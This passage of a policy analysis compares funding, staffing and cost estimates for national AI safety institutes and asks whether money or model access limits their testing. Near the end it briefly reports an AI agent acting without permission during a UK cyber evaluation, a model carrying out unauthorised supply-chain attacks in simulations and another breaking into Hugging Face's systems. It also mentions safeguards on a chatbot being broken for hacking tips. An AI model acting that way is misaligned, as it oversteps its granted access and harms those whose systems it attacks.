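| Australia | A$29.9m | About A$7.5m a year if it covers four years | Unclear |
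| India | ₹204.6m over five years | Amount released unclear | Unclear, mostly university researchers |

Safety's share of public AI money was similar in three of the countries, at 0.3 per cent in Japan's regular budget for FY2025, 0.3 per cent in South Korea's plan for 2027 and 0.2 per cent in India's five-year mission. The governments define both safety and AI spending differently, so the similarity is partly a coincidence. But the shares are so small that changing the definitions would hardly alter their order of magnitude, and any of the three governments could double its safety money by delaying a minor computing project.

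Japan's institute is the only one of the five with evidence of a large increase since it opened, and the only one with dated staff targets, including one for March 2027. Its ¥8.8 billion is about 2 per cent of the AI measures in the FY2025 economic package, which Takaichi put at more than ¥400 billion. South Korea's institute has six evaluators and no known staff target.

Money is probably the main constraint in only some of these countries. Japan has more money than it can spend with its present staff, and needs more people and a stable budget to keep them. South Korea's safety budget could support more evaluators, but its institute also lacks computing power and access to unreleased models. The budgets in Australia and India are too small for a testing team the size of Britain's, however well they recruit.

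## Cross-country comparisons and why the figures do not match

Four organisations compared the institutes' funding in September and October 2024, and two of them reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found "significant variations in funding levels", with Britain well ahead. CSIS found "strong similarities in funding and staff size", with Britain as an exception. Both used mostly the same sums for the same institutes, but one compared totals and the other yearly budgets. Several similar choices can move a country from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

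### Four studies and where their numbers came from

The Centre for Future Generations compared institutes' funding using desk research and interviews with institute staff and other researchers. Its table lists £100 million for the UK institute, with "funding secured until 2030", and $10 million for the US centre for 2024/25. It also lists €46.5 million for the EU AI Office and $37 million for Singapore, both labelled as set-up funding, and marks funding for Japan and France as "unclear". The table omits Canada, but the text gives a figure of C$50 million over 2024–29.

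The table's British entry gives 2030 as the end date for an initial investment of over £100 million. In the think tank's text, that date applies to a separate commitment to keep yearly funding at its 2024–25 level. The table therefore implies spending of about £17 million a year. If the 2024–25 budget was the £50 million that CSIS heard about, the text implies £50 million a year, or £300 million over the six years to March 2030.

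Araujo and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, copied their funding column, including the British entry, from the Centre for Future Generations' table. The exception was Canada's figure, which came from a speech by the deputy prime minister. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also took its totals from the Centre for Future Generations. Three of the four comparisons therefore share one source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

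CSIS collected its own figures from public statements and conversations with officials. It concluded that yearly budgets "hover around $10 million", which fairly described the plans in 2024. The US centre had $10 million, Canada's plan and Singapore's 2022 grant each averaged about $7 million a year, and a tentative South Korean plan was for $7 million to $14 million. CSIS could not establish Canada's funding period, although the Centre for Future Generations had already published it.

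Staff estimates also differ. Araujo and colleagues put the US centre at around a dozen people, while CSIS put the more established institutes at 20 to 30 each. Some of the gap may reflect timing, because Araujo and colleagues' figure is for August 2024. It may also depend on whether the figures include staff on loan from other agencies.

The Centre for Future Generations also compared how quickly the bodies hired. Within 81 days, the taskforce that preceded the UK institute had recruited people with over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories. The US centre had hired the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. After 104 days, the EU AI Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist. These counts start when each body announced its leaders. If they start when the body itself was announced, the EU falls a further 40 days behind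 the US and 80 behind the UK. The same passage misstates the UK taskforce's 150 years of research experience as 150 hours.

*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a newer overview that Kore and Dhawan published in 2025 for the non-profit All Tech Is Human, has no table of budgets. It sorts countries into those with a working institute, those that have announced one and those that belong to the network without one. It also cites CSIS as describing several joint projects that the network had "launched", but the CSIS paper came out before the network's first meeting and only recommends joint work that members could do.

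### Testing the Center for AI Policy's ranking

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) ranks the institutes by total announced funding in US dollars. The United States comes last, behind Britain, the EU, Singapore and Canada. The table below recalculates the ranking from the same totals at approximate 2024 exchange rates and adds the number of years each total covers.

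| | Announced total | Years covered | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | $130m | Six, if "until 2030" is right | $22m |
| EU AI Office | $51m | Not stated; five assumed | $10m |
| Singapore | $37m | Five | $7m |
| Canada | $36m | Five | $7m |
| US centre | $10m | One | $10m |

The ranking compares a one-year sum for the United States with sums covering about five or six years for the others. When the sums are converted to yearly amounts, the United States rises from last to joint second. The Center for AI Policy anticipated this objection and adjusted for the periods in a second chart. It concluded that American funding would still be "middling at best", which is about right for 2024.

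That result depends on how many years the EU's €46.5 million covered, which the Center for AI Policy had to assume. Over three years it would be $17 million a year, clearly more than the US centre had, but over six it would be $8.5 million a year, which is less. Britain's lead is also uncertain, since £50 million a year would be $65 million, three times the figure in the table.

The Center for AI Policy describes the American money as "authorized for FY24/25", but Congress appropriated it, and did so for FY2024. A reader who takes "24/25" to mean two years will calculate $5 million a year and again rank the United States last.

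The second chart also includes private investment in AI, on the argument that a country with a much larger AI industry should spend more on safety. This is a reasonable view of who should pay but a poor measure of what an institute can do, because testing a model costs about the same however many AI companies its developer's home country has. Most of the institutes also want to test the same few American models.

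Japan and France are missing from the ranking because neither had announced a budget at the time. Leaving them out was right, but readers could mistake the chart of five bodies for a complete list, and Japan now has one of the largest sums of money of any institute.

### Periods and currency symbols

Mixing time periods and currencies causes the biggest errors in casual comparisons. OMFIF gave Canada's funding as "$50m" and the American funding as "$10m", but the Canadian sum is in Canadian dollars and covers five years. It comes to about US$7 million a year, so the US centre had more per year.

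The blog hey.paris calls Australia's "$29.9 million" "a fraction" of Britain's £100 million. After conversion it is about a seventh, though a reader who mistakes Australian for US dollars would make it more than a fifth. But the Australian money covers four years, and Britain had allocated £66 million for 2025–26 alone. On a yearly basis, Australia's institute gets about an eighteenth of what the UK institute had that year.

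Exchange-rate changes matter much less. CSIS converted pounds at $1.30 in 2024, and Hürriyet Daily News converted the extra £120 million at about $1.34 in October 2026. The difference raises the UK institute's £60 million from $78 million to about $80 million.

Comparisons between countries depend on whether budgets are converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power rates, at which the same goods and services would cost the same in both countries. In the mid-2020s, the purchasing power rate was roughly ¥95 to the dollar for Japan and ₹20 for India, while market rates were about ¥150 and ₹85. India's AI safety funding is therefore worth $2.4 million at market rates and about $10 million in local purchasing power.

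Japan's rank against Britain can depend on the exchange rate used. Japan's one-off ¥8.8 billion is $59 million at market rates, compared with Britain's $80 million. At purchasing power rates it is about $93 million, compared with $88 million for Britain. Purchasing power rates suit salaries and local services, but institutes buy chips and cloud computing at world prices. If half of each budget goes on things sold at world prices, Japan has about $76 million and Britain about $84 million. No country publishes the actual split.

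### Grants that leave the institute

Some institutes fund outside research, and some comparisons count that money as spending on the institute's own work. Canada is the clearest case, because CIFAR distributes 54 per cent of the C$50 million to university researchers. Canada has about US$7 million a year including these grants, of which the government's own part is about US$3 million.

The AI Security Institute advertises more than £15 million in grants, which could have a similar effect. If all of that money came out of the £60 million for 2026–27, the UK institute would have less than £45 million for its own staff, contracts and computing.

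Whether to include grants depends on what is being compared. A measure of public money for safety research should include them, while a measure of testing capacity should not. Mixing the two makes the comparison meaningless, for example if Canada's total includes its grants while Britain's leaves out grants that came from another budget.

### Computing time that appears in no budget

Testing advanced models takes a lot of computing, and the UK institute gets some of it without paying market prices. Its website lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, five times the £300 million that the government advertised in 2023. The larger total includes a programme for exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. It is unclear how many more hours of computing the institute gets.

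The £1.5 billion is the cost of the machines, which the institute shares with university researchers and others. They last for several years, and any still under construction can't be used yet. Dividing the cost by the machines' working life in years and multiplying by the institute's share of the hours gives a rough annual value for the institute's part. The table uses a five-year life, or £300 million a year before applying the institute's share.

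| Institute's share of machine time | Value per year | Compared with the £60m allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £3m | 5% |
| 5% | £15m | 25% |
| 10% | £30m | 50% |

Including electricity and operators would raise these values, and commercial rental prices could be much higher. The table also leaves out the value of priority. When a company offers a new model for testing a few days before release, an institute at the front of the queue can start at once, while one at the back with the same number of hours may miss the release.

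The free computing could increase the UK institute's resources by anywhere from a small amount to half, so comparing cash budgets probably understates the British lead. Other institutes may get similar help. The US centre works with the Energy Department, which owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, but it is unclear how much the centre uses them.

Companies also provide resources in kind, and governments have begun to assign them a monetary value. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments" for a new body that will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's list of the same measures breaks this down into £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

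Two-thirds of that headline figure is therefore company credits rather than public money. A company can value credits at its list price even if they cost it less to provide, and a figure given as "up to" is still accurate if the laboratory never uses them. A ranking by headline figures would put this laboratory above the UK institute, whose plan for the four years from April 2026 was £240 million. The UK institute also lists early access to companies' models among its resources but doesn't put a price on it. If it priced that access in the same way, its announced funding could rise sharply without any change in what it does.

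### Borrowed staff and missing budget lines

When a host agency lends staff to an institute and keeps paying them, the institute's budget understates what it costs to run. Japan's institute planned to borrow 13 people from ministries. If each costs ¥20 million a year and the ministries keep paying them, the institute's budget leaves out ¥260 million a year, more than two-thirds of the ¥380 million it received in the FY2024 supplementary budget. An institute that hired the same 13 people itself would need to budget for that amount.

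Borrowing also distorts comparisons of money per person. Japan's ¥8.8 billion comes to about $1.9 million for each of the 31 staff its institute had in April 2026, compared with $400,000 for each of the UK institute's 200 or so staff. Most of the Japanese money will pay for work by people other than those 31, so the ratio does not describe staff working conditions.

France relies most on borrowed staff, because INESIA's member bodies probably pay everyone who works on it. France's entry in a comparison table should be blank, not zero, because engineers at the national measurement laboratory may be doing the same work as staff at an institute with a budget line.

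### Old money, and a regulator among laboratories

The Centre for Future Generations noted that it was unclear how much was left of Singapore's 2022 grant. The Center for AI Policy nevertheless counted the full $37 million in its ranking, placing it ahead of Canada's new funding.

The EU's €46.5 million was likewise new to the AI Office but not to the EU. Relabelled money like this counts in full towards what an institute can spend, but it is not new government funding. The published comparisons do not distinguish between an institute's total budget and the money its government has added.

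The AI Office's money also has to pay for its work as a regulator. If the set-up money covered five years and was divided in proportion to staff, the safety unit, with 38 of the office's 145 staff, would have about $3 million a year. The whole office appears to have $11 million a year. In 2024 CSIS avoided this problem by comparing only the safety unit with the national institutes, but it expected the unit to have about 50 staff, and the unit was still smaller than that almost two years later.

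### Budgets instead of spending

None of the published comparisons uses actual spending, because no government publishes what its institute spends each year. Budgets may be a poor guide to spending, since related bodies have fallen far short of theirs. Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence spent 42 per cent of its 2024–25 budget. India's government cut its AI programme's budgets partway through each of the first two years, to 38 per cent of the original sums.

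Japan's institute is more likely to underspend than the UK's, which has been hiring since 2023 and has had time to turn its budget into staff and contracts. Japan's received its large increase only in early 2026. If it spent 42 per cent of its $59 million budget, the same share as the British incubator, it would spend about $25 million. Budget comparisons therefore tend to overstate spending by whichever country has most recently announced an increase.

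### All the institutes in one table

The table converts the best figure for each institute into US dollars a year. It uses the October 2026 news report's rate of $1.34 to the pound and the 2024 studies' rates of $0.72 to the Canadian dollar and $0.74 to the Singapore dollar. The other rates are approximate: $1.15 to the euro, $0.65 to the Australian dollar, and ¥150, ₩1,400 and ₹85 to the US dollar. A 10 per cent error in any of these would matter less than the gaps in the column on what the money includes.

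| | Money per year | Period | What it includes | Staff | Confidence in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | $80m | 2026–27 allocation | R&D money, possibly with grants; no free computing and none of the extra £120m | About 200, over 100 of them technical | High for the budget; spending unknown |
| Japan | $59m | One supplementary budget, partly for work to March 2027 | Contractors and robot research elsewhere | 31, some part-time | High for the sum, low as a yearly rate |
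| US centre | $15m | FY2026 | Up to $10m from Congress and about $5m of a loan | Unclear; 12 to 30 in 2024 | Medium |
| EU AI Office | $11m | Five years assumed | Set-up money for the whole office | 145, with 38 in the safety unit | Low |
| Singapore | $7m | Five years from 2022 | A grant for the earlier centre, with privacy research | Unclear | Low |
| Canada | $7m | Five years from 2024 | Grants through CIFAR, 54% of the total | Unclear | Medium |
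| Australia | $5m | Four years | The institute; split unknown | Unclear | Medium |
| India | $0.5m | Five years from 2024 | Safety research projects, mostly at universities | Unclear | Low |
| South Korea | Unknown, probably under $20m | 2027 | The limit is the science ministry's whole safety budget | Six evaluators and other staff | Low |
| France | Unknown | – | Four existing bodies | Unclear | None |
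| Germany | Unknown | From 2026 | Existing capacity at two federal agencies | Unclear | None |
| Kenya | No institute known | – | – | – | – |

The American figure is IFP's. Without the loan, the figure for FY2027 is probably lower so far.

The British figure is the most likely to change soon. On the most natural reading of the extra £120 million, it will rise to £100 million ($134 million) a year, more than the yearly figures for the next seven bodies combined.

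### How the ranking moves when the rule changes

The next table gives three rankings of the eight bodies with usable figures. The headline sum is each body's largest recent sum, regardless of the period it covers, which is close to the Center for AI Policy's method. The yearly sum comes from the table above.

The last column estimates each institute's recurring money for its own testing and research. It leaves out Canada's university grants, the American loan, the EU's other units and the UK institute's advertised £15 million in grants. For Japan, it uses the ¥380 million from before the large increase. Singapore has no rank in this column because its only known grant was for a different purpose.

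| | Headline sum | Yearly sum | Recurring money for own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 1st ($322m) | 1st ($80m) | 1st ($60m) |
| Japan | 2nd ($59m) | 2nd ($59m) | 6th ($2.5m) |
| EU | 3rd ($53m) | 4th ($11m) | 5th ($2.8m) |
| Singapore | 4th ($37m) | 5th ($7.4m) | Not ranked |
| Canada | 5th ($36m) | 6th ($7.2m) | 4th ($3.3m) |
| Australia | 6th ($19m) | 7th ($4.9m) | 3rd ($4.9m) |
| US centre | 7th ($10m) | 3rd ($15m) | 2nd ($10m) |
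| India | 8th ($2.4m) | 8th ($0.5m) | 7th ($0.5m) |

The US centre moves from seventh to second, and Japan falls from second to sixth. Britain stays first and India last in all three columns, and both positions are fairly safe because the gaps are large. Japan could challenge Britain's lead only if its budget is adjusted for purchasing power and its one-off sum is counted as a normal year's budget.

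The middle of the last column is much less reliable. Only $2.4 million separates third place from sixth, and changing one assumption could reorder those four bodies. If the EU's set-up money covered three years, its safety unit would have $4.7 million a year, almost as much as Australia. If Canada's ministry and research council provide staff from their own budgets, Canada could have more than either. The figures support only three rough groups, with Britain first, the United States second and everyone else third. Japan's place depends on whether its increase lasts.

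Ranking by staff instead of money changes the order below Britain. The EU's safety unit, with 38 staff, comes second. Japan and the United States could come in either order, depending on whether people on loan are counted. South Korea, with six evaluators, would be near the bottom of a list by technical staff, although its government budgets more for AI safety than Canada's or Australia's does.

### Network members without a separately funded institute

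The international network had ten members in 2026. For five of them, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, there is a sum that the government or legislature set aside for the institute itself. The other five are harder to place:

- Kenya joined in 2024 without an institute, and there is no sign that it has set one up. CSIS noted at the time that the government had not said whether it would.
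- France has an institute with no known budget of its own.
- Singapore gave the title to a centre that already had a grant.
- South Korea's institute has staff and a host, but no known budget line.
- The EU is a member through the AI Office, whose safety unit has no published budget.

Kore and Dhawan define an established institute as one with defined leadership, funding and operations. Read strictly, this definition would exclude several of these five because of their funding, although the EU and South Korea have both hired people to test models or supervise their developers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government is expanding or shrinking an institute that has no budget line, though such an institute can still do good work.

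A comparison limited to members of the international network of AI safety institutes would leave out India, which has set money aside for AI safety but is not a member. Germany signed the Seoul statement in 2024, but the final place in the network went to Kenya, which apparently has no institute. Germany now has one.

### What governments would have to publish

A sound comparison needs about a page of figures from each government every year:

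- the institute's allocation and outturn, with the exact months they cover, in its own currency;
- the outturn split into pay, computing, contracts and grants to other organisations;
- how much of the money is new, and how much came from another programme, a loan or a company;
- the hours of computing that the institute used without paying for them, and the type of machine;
- average full-time equivalents over the year, with technical staff, secondees and contractors listed separately, and who pays the secondees;
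- the number of approved posts that are empty.

The most useful figures would be actual spending (outturn) and staff in full-time equivalents. These two figures for each country would be enough to make most of the disagreements above small. A breakdown of spending into pay and other costs would also let researchers convert salaries at purchasing power rates and computing at market rates, instead of guessing an even split.

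Most of this information must already exist, because departments need it to pay staff and close their accounts. The American bill that would establish the centre in law would require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, and an equivalent report elsewhere would cost little. Reporting would be harder in France and Singapore, because several bodies in France and a university in Singapore would have to record how much time their staff spend on the institute's work.

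Yearly totals are much less sensitive than detailed lists of tests or of computing by project, which might help an adversary. Governments could still object on security grounds, but Britain already publishes the UK institute's allocation and a combined budget for its three intelligence agencies.

Incentives are a bigger obstacle to comparable figures than secrecy. CSIS recommended that members who contribute more money, staff and expertise to the network have more say in running it. If members adopted that rule without common definitions, every government would have a reason to count university grants, shared supercomputers and part-time secondees in full. The network would need to agree on definitions before tying influence to the figures.

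## Estimates of what the work costs, and whether the institutes have enough

The US centre had roughly $15 million in FY2026, while the most detailed estimate of the cost of its official tasks is $84 million a year. The UK institute has a budget of about that size, and the MPs who reported on AI safety in November 2026 were more concerned about its access to models than about its budget. A government can keep its funding promise in full and still give an institute too little, or miss the promise without doing harm if the institute could not have used the money.

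### From a list of tasks to $84 million

The estimate comes from the think tank IFP and is dated 13 May 2026 on its *Emerging Technology* page. IFP started from the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the centre's new role. The Action Plan lists what agencies "should" do, so much of the total is the cost of carrying out non-binding recommendations.

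IFP sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated the staff each would need, based on conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations and the size of bodies such as the UK institute. It assumed that each person would cost about $350,000 a year. This is $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries.

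IFP adds leadership and support staff, then 10 per cent of the pay bill for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. In the table below, the first four rows and the total are IFP's own figures, and the others are calculated from its percentages.

| Part of the $84 million | $ million |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
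| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership, operations and other support | About 12.7 |
| Other overheads | About 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | About 7.1 |
| Computing | About 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84** |

Almost three-quarters of the money for the four groups is for building and running tests. Running them takes a lot of labour. A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions it gets, so testers have to try many set-ups to find its highest ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

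On these assumptions, the $84 million centre would employ about 185 people. It could test more models more often, help the intelligence agencies decide what information to collect on foreign AI projects, and help set up a centre where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks.

The "limited" version would cost $26 million and employ about 57 people. IFP describes it as the smallest centre that would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan. It could run the core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda and hidden backdoors. It could hold two meetings a year with outside groups and send a small team to international standards bodies. It could not run hackathons, work with the defence research agency DARPA, or help companies protect their models from theft.

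IFP counts $15 million for FY2026, including half of the expiring loan. That is 58 per cent of the limited budget and 18 per cent of the full one, and at the same rates it would pay for about 33 people. The president's request of $27 million for FY2027 would cover the limited budget with $1 million to spare. But the administration wrote the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which IFP considers a marked jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

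### The assumptions behind the total

Nearly every item in the calculation is a percentage of pay, so the total depends mainly on the number of staff and the cost of each. The table shows how much a few changes would affect the total.

| Change to the calculation | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| None | $84m |
| Each person costs 20 per cent more | $101m |
| Computing takes three times the share | $95m |
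| No separate 10 per cent for overheads | $76m |
| A fifth fewer staff, because other agencies build some of the tests | $67m |

IFP's estimate of about $454,000 per person, including overheads, contracts and computing, looks about right. NIST's plan for the FY2027 expansion works out at about $470,000 for each of its 34 new posts, and the UK institute's £60 million is about $400,000 for each of its about 200 staff. IFP may count some overheads twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's running costs, but it also acknowledges that a flat salary understates the cost of senior researchers.

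The staff estimate is less certain. IFP checked its teams against the UK institute's, so the similar size of the two bodies does not independently confirm the estimate. IFP assumes that a finished test can run for many years without a major update, so engineers can build tests early on and then move to other work. If models outgrow a test within a year or two, the centre will have to keep most of those engineers building tests. IFP also assigns few staff to testing general abilities, because it thinks industry does this well, and it expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help with tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

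The precision of IFP's $84 million headline figure is therefore a little misleading. IFP writes "at least $84 million" in its summary and "up to $84M" in its appendix. A range of roughly $65 million to $115 million would be fairer, and even the low end is more than four times the FY2026 budget.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does, but this is too high. Britain's £66 million for 2025–26 was about 0.005 per cent of public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion. The same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending would be roughly $350 million. Neither estimate measures how much the centre needs. The New York Times also exaggerated the gap when it compared £360 million of British funding with about $10 million for the US centre in 2026. The British sum must cover several years, since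 the allocation for 2026–27 was £60 million. The yearly ratio is about five to one.

### Other sums that officials and legislators have named

Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would authorise $20 million a year, told a House hearing on 22 July 2026 that the need would be "closer to $100 million a year" once "the dust settles". He had withdrawn an amendment for that sum a month earlier. According to FedScoop, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for it. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Obernolte cited the incident as a reason for urgency. The $100 million is his own judgement, and he gave no breakdown of it.

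Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he named no sum and did not commit the administration to more than the $27 million it had already requested. Federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The $84 million would be less than 2 per cent of the $5 billion in that headline.

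In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent appropriators a letter asking Congress to increase funding for NIST and the centre, again without giving a figure. The signatories included IFP and business groups, so some companies that use or sell AI want a larger centre too.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities, and its estimate is higher. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If the government spread the set-up cost over five years, the yearly total would be $98 million to $210 million.

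| Sum | $ million a year | Compared with FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 funding, including the loan | 15 | – |
| Obernolte's bill | 20 | 1.3 times |
| IFP, limited version | 26 | 1.7 times |
| President's FY2027 request | 27 | 1.8 times |
| Federation of American Scientists, running costs only | 67–155 | 4.5 to 10 times |
| IFP, full version | 84 | 5.6 times |
| Obernolte's own view | About 100 | 6.7 times |

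The sums fall into two groups, $20 million to $27 million and $67 million or more. The lower ones pay for a small body that tests the most worrying abilities of the most important models. The higher ones pay for one like the UK institute, in some cases with secure facilities. Much of the disagreement over the centre's budget is therefore about which kind of body the United States should have.

### The case that the institutes are underfunded

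Testing is becoming more expensive because models can now complete long tasks. The New York Times reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and that in spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. Each attempt uses far more computing than a list of questions, and testers need many attempts to get a reliable result. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, which suggests that even the best-funded institute has to limit its computing.

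There are also more models to test. The UK's AI Security Institute measured that openly available models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattacks, so a government may have less than half a year to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. The pace may increase further. In November the institute wrote to the prime minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records that the prime minister read this passage to MPs. If companies release twice as many important models, an institute of the same size must skip half of them or spend half as long on each.

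Higher pay would also raise the cost. If AI companies raise salaries by a fifth, the institutes have to do the same or otherwise lose staff, and matching the raise would take the $84 million estimate to $101 million for the same number of tests.

The security incidents of 2026 have added work that the May costing could not have included. During a routine cyber evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute found an AI agent doing things it had no permission to do, and published an incident report. On 1 October the institute described how it had changed the security of its tests and what work remained. On 28 September it had reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than the company's earlier models did.

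Institutes therefore need to contain the models they test as well as measure them. This requires isolated networks, monitoring and secure buildings, for which IFP has no separate item. The set-up costs in the Federation of American Scientists proposal may be a better guide to these costs, although its range is wide. Britain has already responded with an extra £120 million for its institute, which Hürriyet Daily News reported in the context of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

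IFP also cites the response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April in support of its case. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still did not have access to the model weeks later. A better-funded centre might have given earlier warning, but a larger budget for the centre would not necessarily have given CISA access.

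### The case that access and people are the tighter limits

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. During that time the institute had its full budget and staff but could not count on seeing new American models before release. It has no legal power to demand a model, and its researchers do not learn how companies train the most advanced ones.

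MPs took up this weakness in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation from companies and access to talent, and wants the government to protect and strengthen both. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, none of which is the institute's budget. The gaps include the lack of legal powers over access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to halt a release.

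The committee still thinks money matters. It says Britain must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier of AI development, and that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. Some of its remedies would also be expensive. If companies had to report incidents and submit evidence of safety before each release, government staff would have to read and check it all. The EU AI Office has such powers and has needed lawyers and investigators as well as testers.

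Larger budgets also do little to remove some obstacles to hiring. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate specialists. Standard interview panels and name-blind applications, meant to make hiring fair, can make rare technical talent harder to spot. Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence struggled to recruit in 2024–25 and spent less than half its budget, so doubling that budget would probably not have sped up hiring.

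In the United States, a different kind of organisation might help more than a larger budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre run by an outside body. Such centres can generally pay more than the civil service and hire more flexibly. The new centre would still cost money, but the spending would not appear in the existing US centre's budget.

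Other organisations can do some of the testing. The president's June 2026 order gave the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, which also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". The letter from Senator Budd's office describes a healthy ecosystem of independent researchers and testing organisations that already work with the leading companies. The $84 million estimate was made three weeks before the order, and it is too high for the centre if these bodies take over enough of the cyber work. Taxpayers may not save money, however, because part of the cost would have moved to agencies whose budgets are mostly secret.

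Shared tools lower everyone's costs. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. A small institute that adopts it can spend its first year testing models instead of writing software. This is a good reason not to expect South Korea or Canada to match Britain's budget.

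Small teams have also done influential work. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, the UK institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, when it released Inspect and its first test results on cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, safeguards and autonomy. The US centre published its assessments of DeepSeek's models on a budget of $10 million to $15 million a year. In 2026 a British team that specialises in breaking safeguards needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

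These successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The 2024 tests covered models that were already public, and models have since become much harder to test. The best-known recent result, the UK institute's assessment of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, came from an organisation of about 200 people. Readers also cannot tell from published work which models an institute did not test or which dangers it missed.

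Funding can also affect access. Companies cooperate partly because the testers are useful to them. Xander Davies, who leads the British team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it finds and then report back. An institute with too few skilled people has less to offer, so it may get less access. Being useful to companies doesn't guarantee access, though, because the 17-day interruption came from the White House, not from dissatisfied companies.

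The two cases probably apply to different countries. A US centre that can afford about 33 people cannot do work that needs 57 people even in its limited version, however good its access. Britain's institute has the staff and money for a broad programme, and its most serious recent setback was political.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

A log of the tests an institute did not run would be the most direct evidence of whether it has enough money and staff. For each important model, the institute could record when it asked for access, when it got it, which tests it planned, and which it dropped and why. If most were dropped for lack of staff or computing, the budget is the main limit. If most were dropped because the company or another government refused or delayed access, more money would do little. Institutes could give the totals to a parliamentary committee in private if publishing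 them would embarrass companies.

Actual spending would help as well. An institute that spends its whole allocation by the end of the year and leaves planned tests undone is short of money. If it regularly returns money, something else is limiting its work, though late budgets can also cause an underspend. Records of failed recruitment would show whether candidates refuse offers because of the salary, which would be a reason for a larger budget, or give up during a nine-month security check, which would be a reason for speeding up the check.

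Three changes in funding will also test the two views over the next two years:

- If the extra £120 million lets the UK institute test more models, or test each one faster, while its access stays the same, money was holding it back.
- Japan's institute received a 23-fold increase but has few staff. If it still depends on contractors for most of its testing in 2028, people were the tighter limit.
- If Congress keeps the US centre near $10 million while its agreements with companies continue, a growing backlog of untested models would support the case for more money.

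None of these will be a controlled experiment. The UK institute has changed departments, and ministers may give it new powers in the same period. Models will also become harder to test, so an institute could improve and still take longer to test each one. Repeating the same tests on successive models would partly solve this problem, as long as the institute also recorded the staff time and computing each round used.
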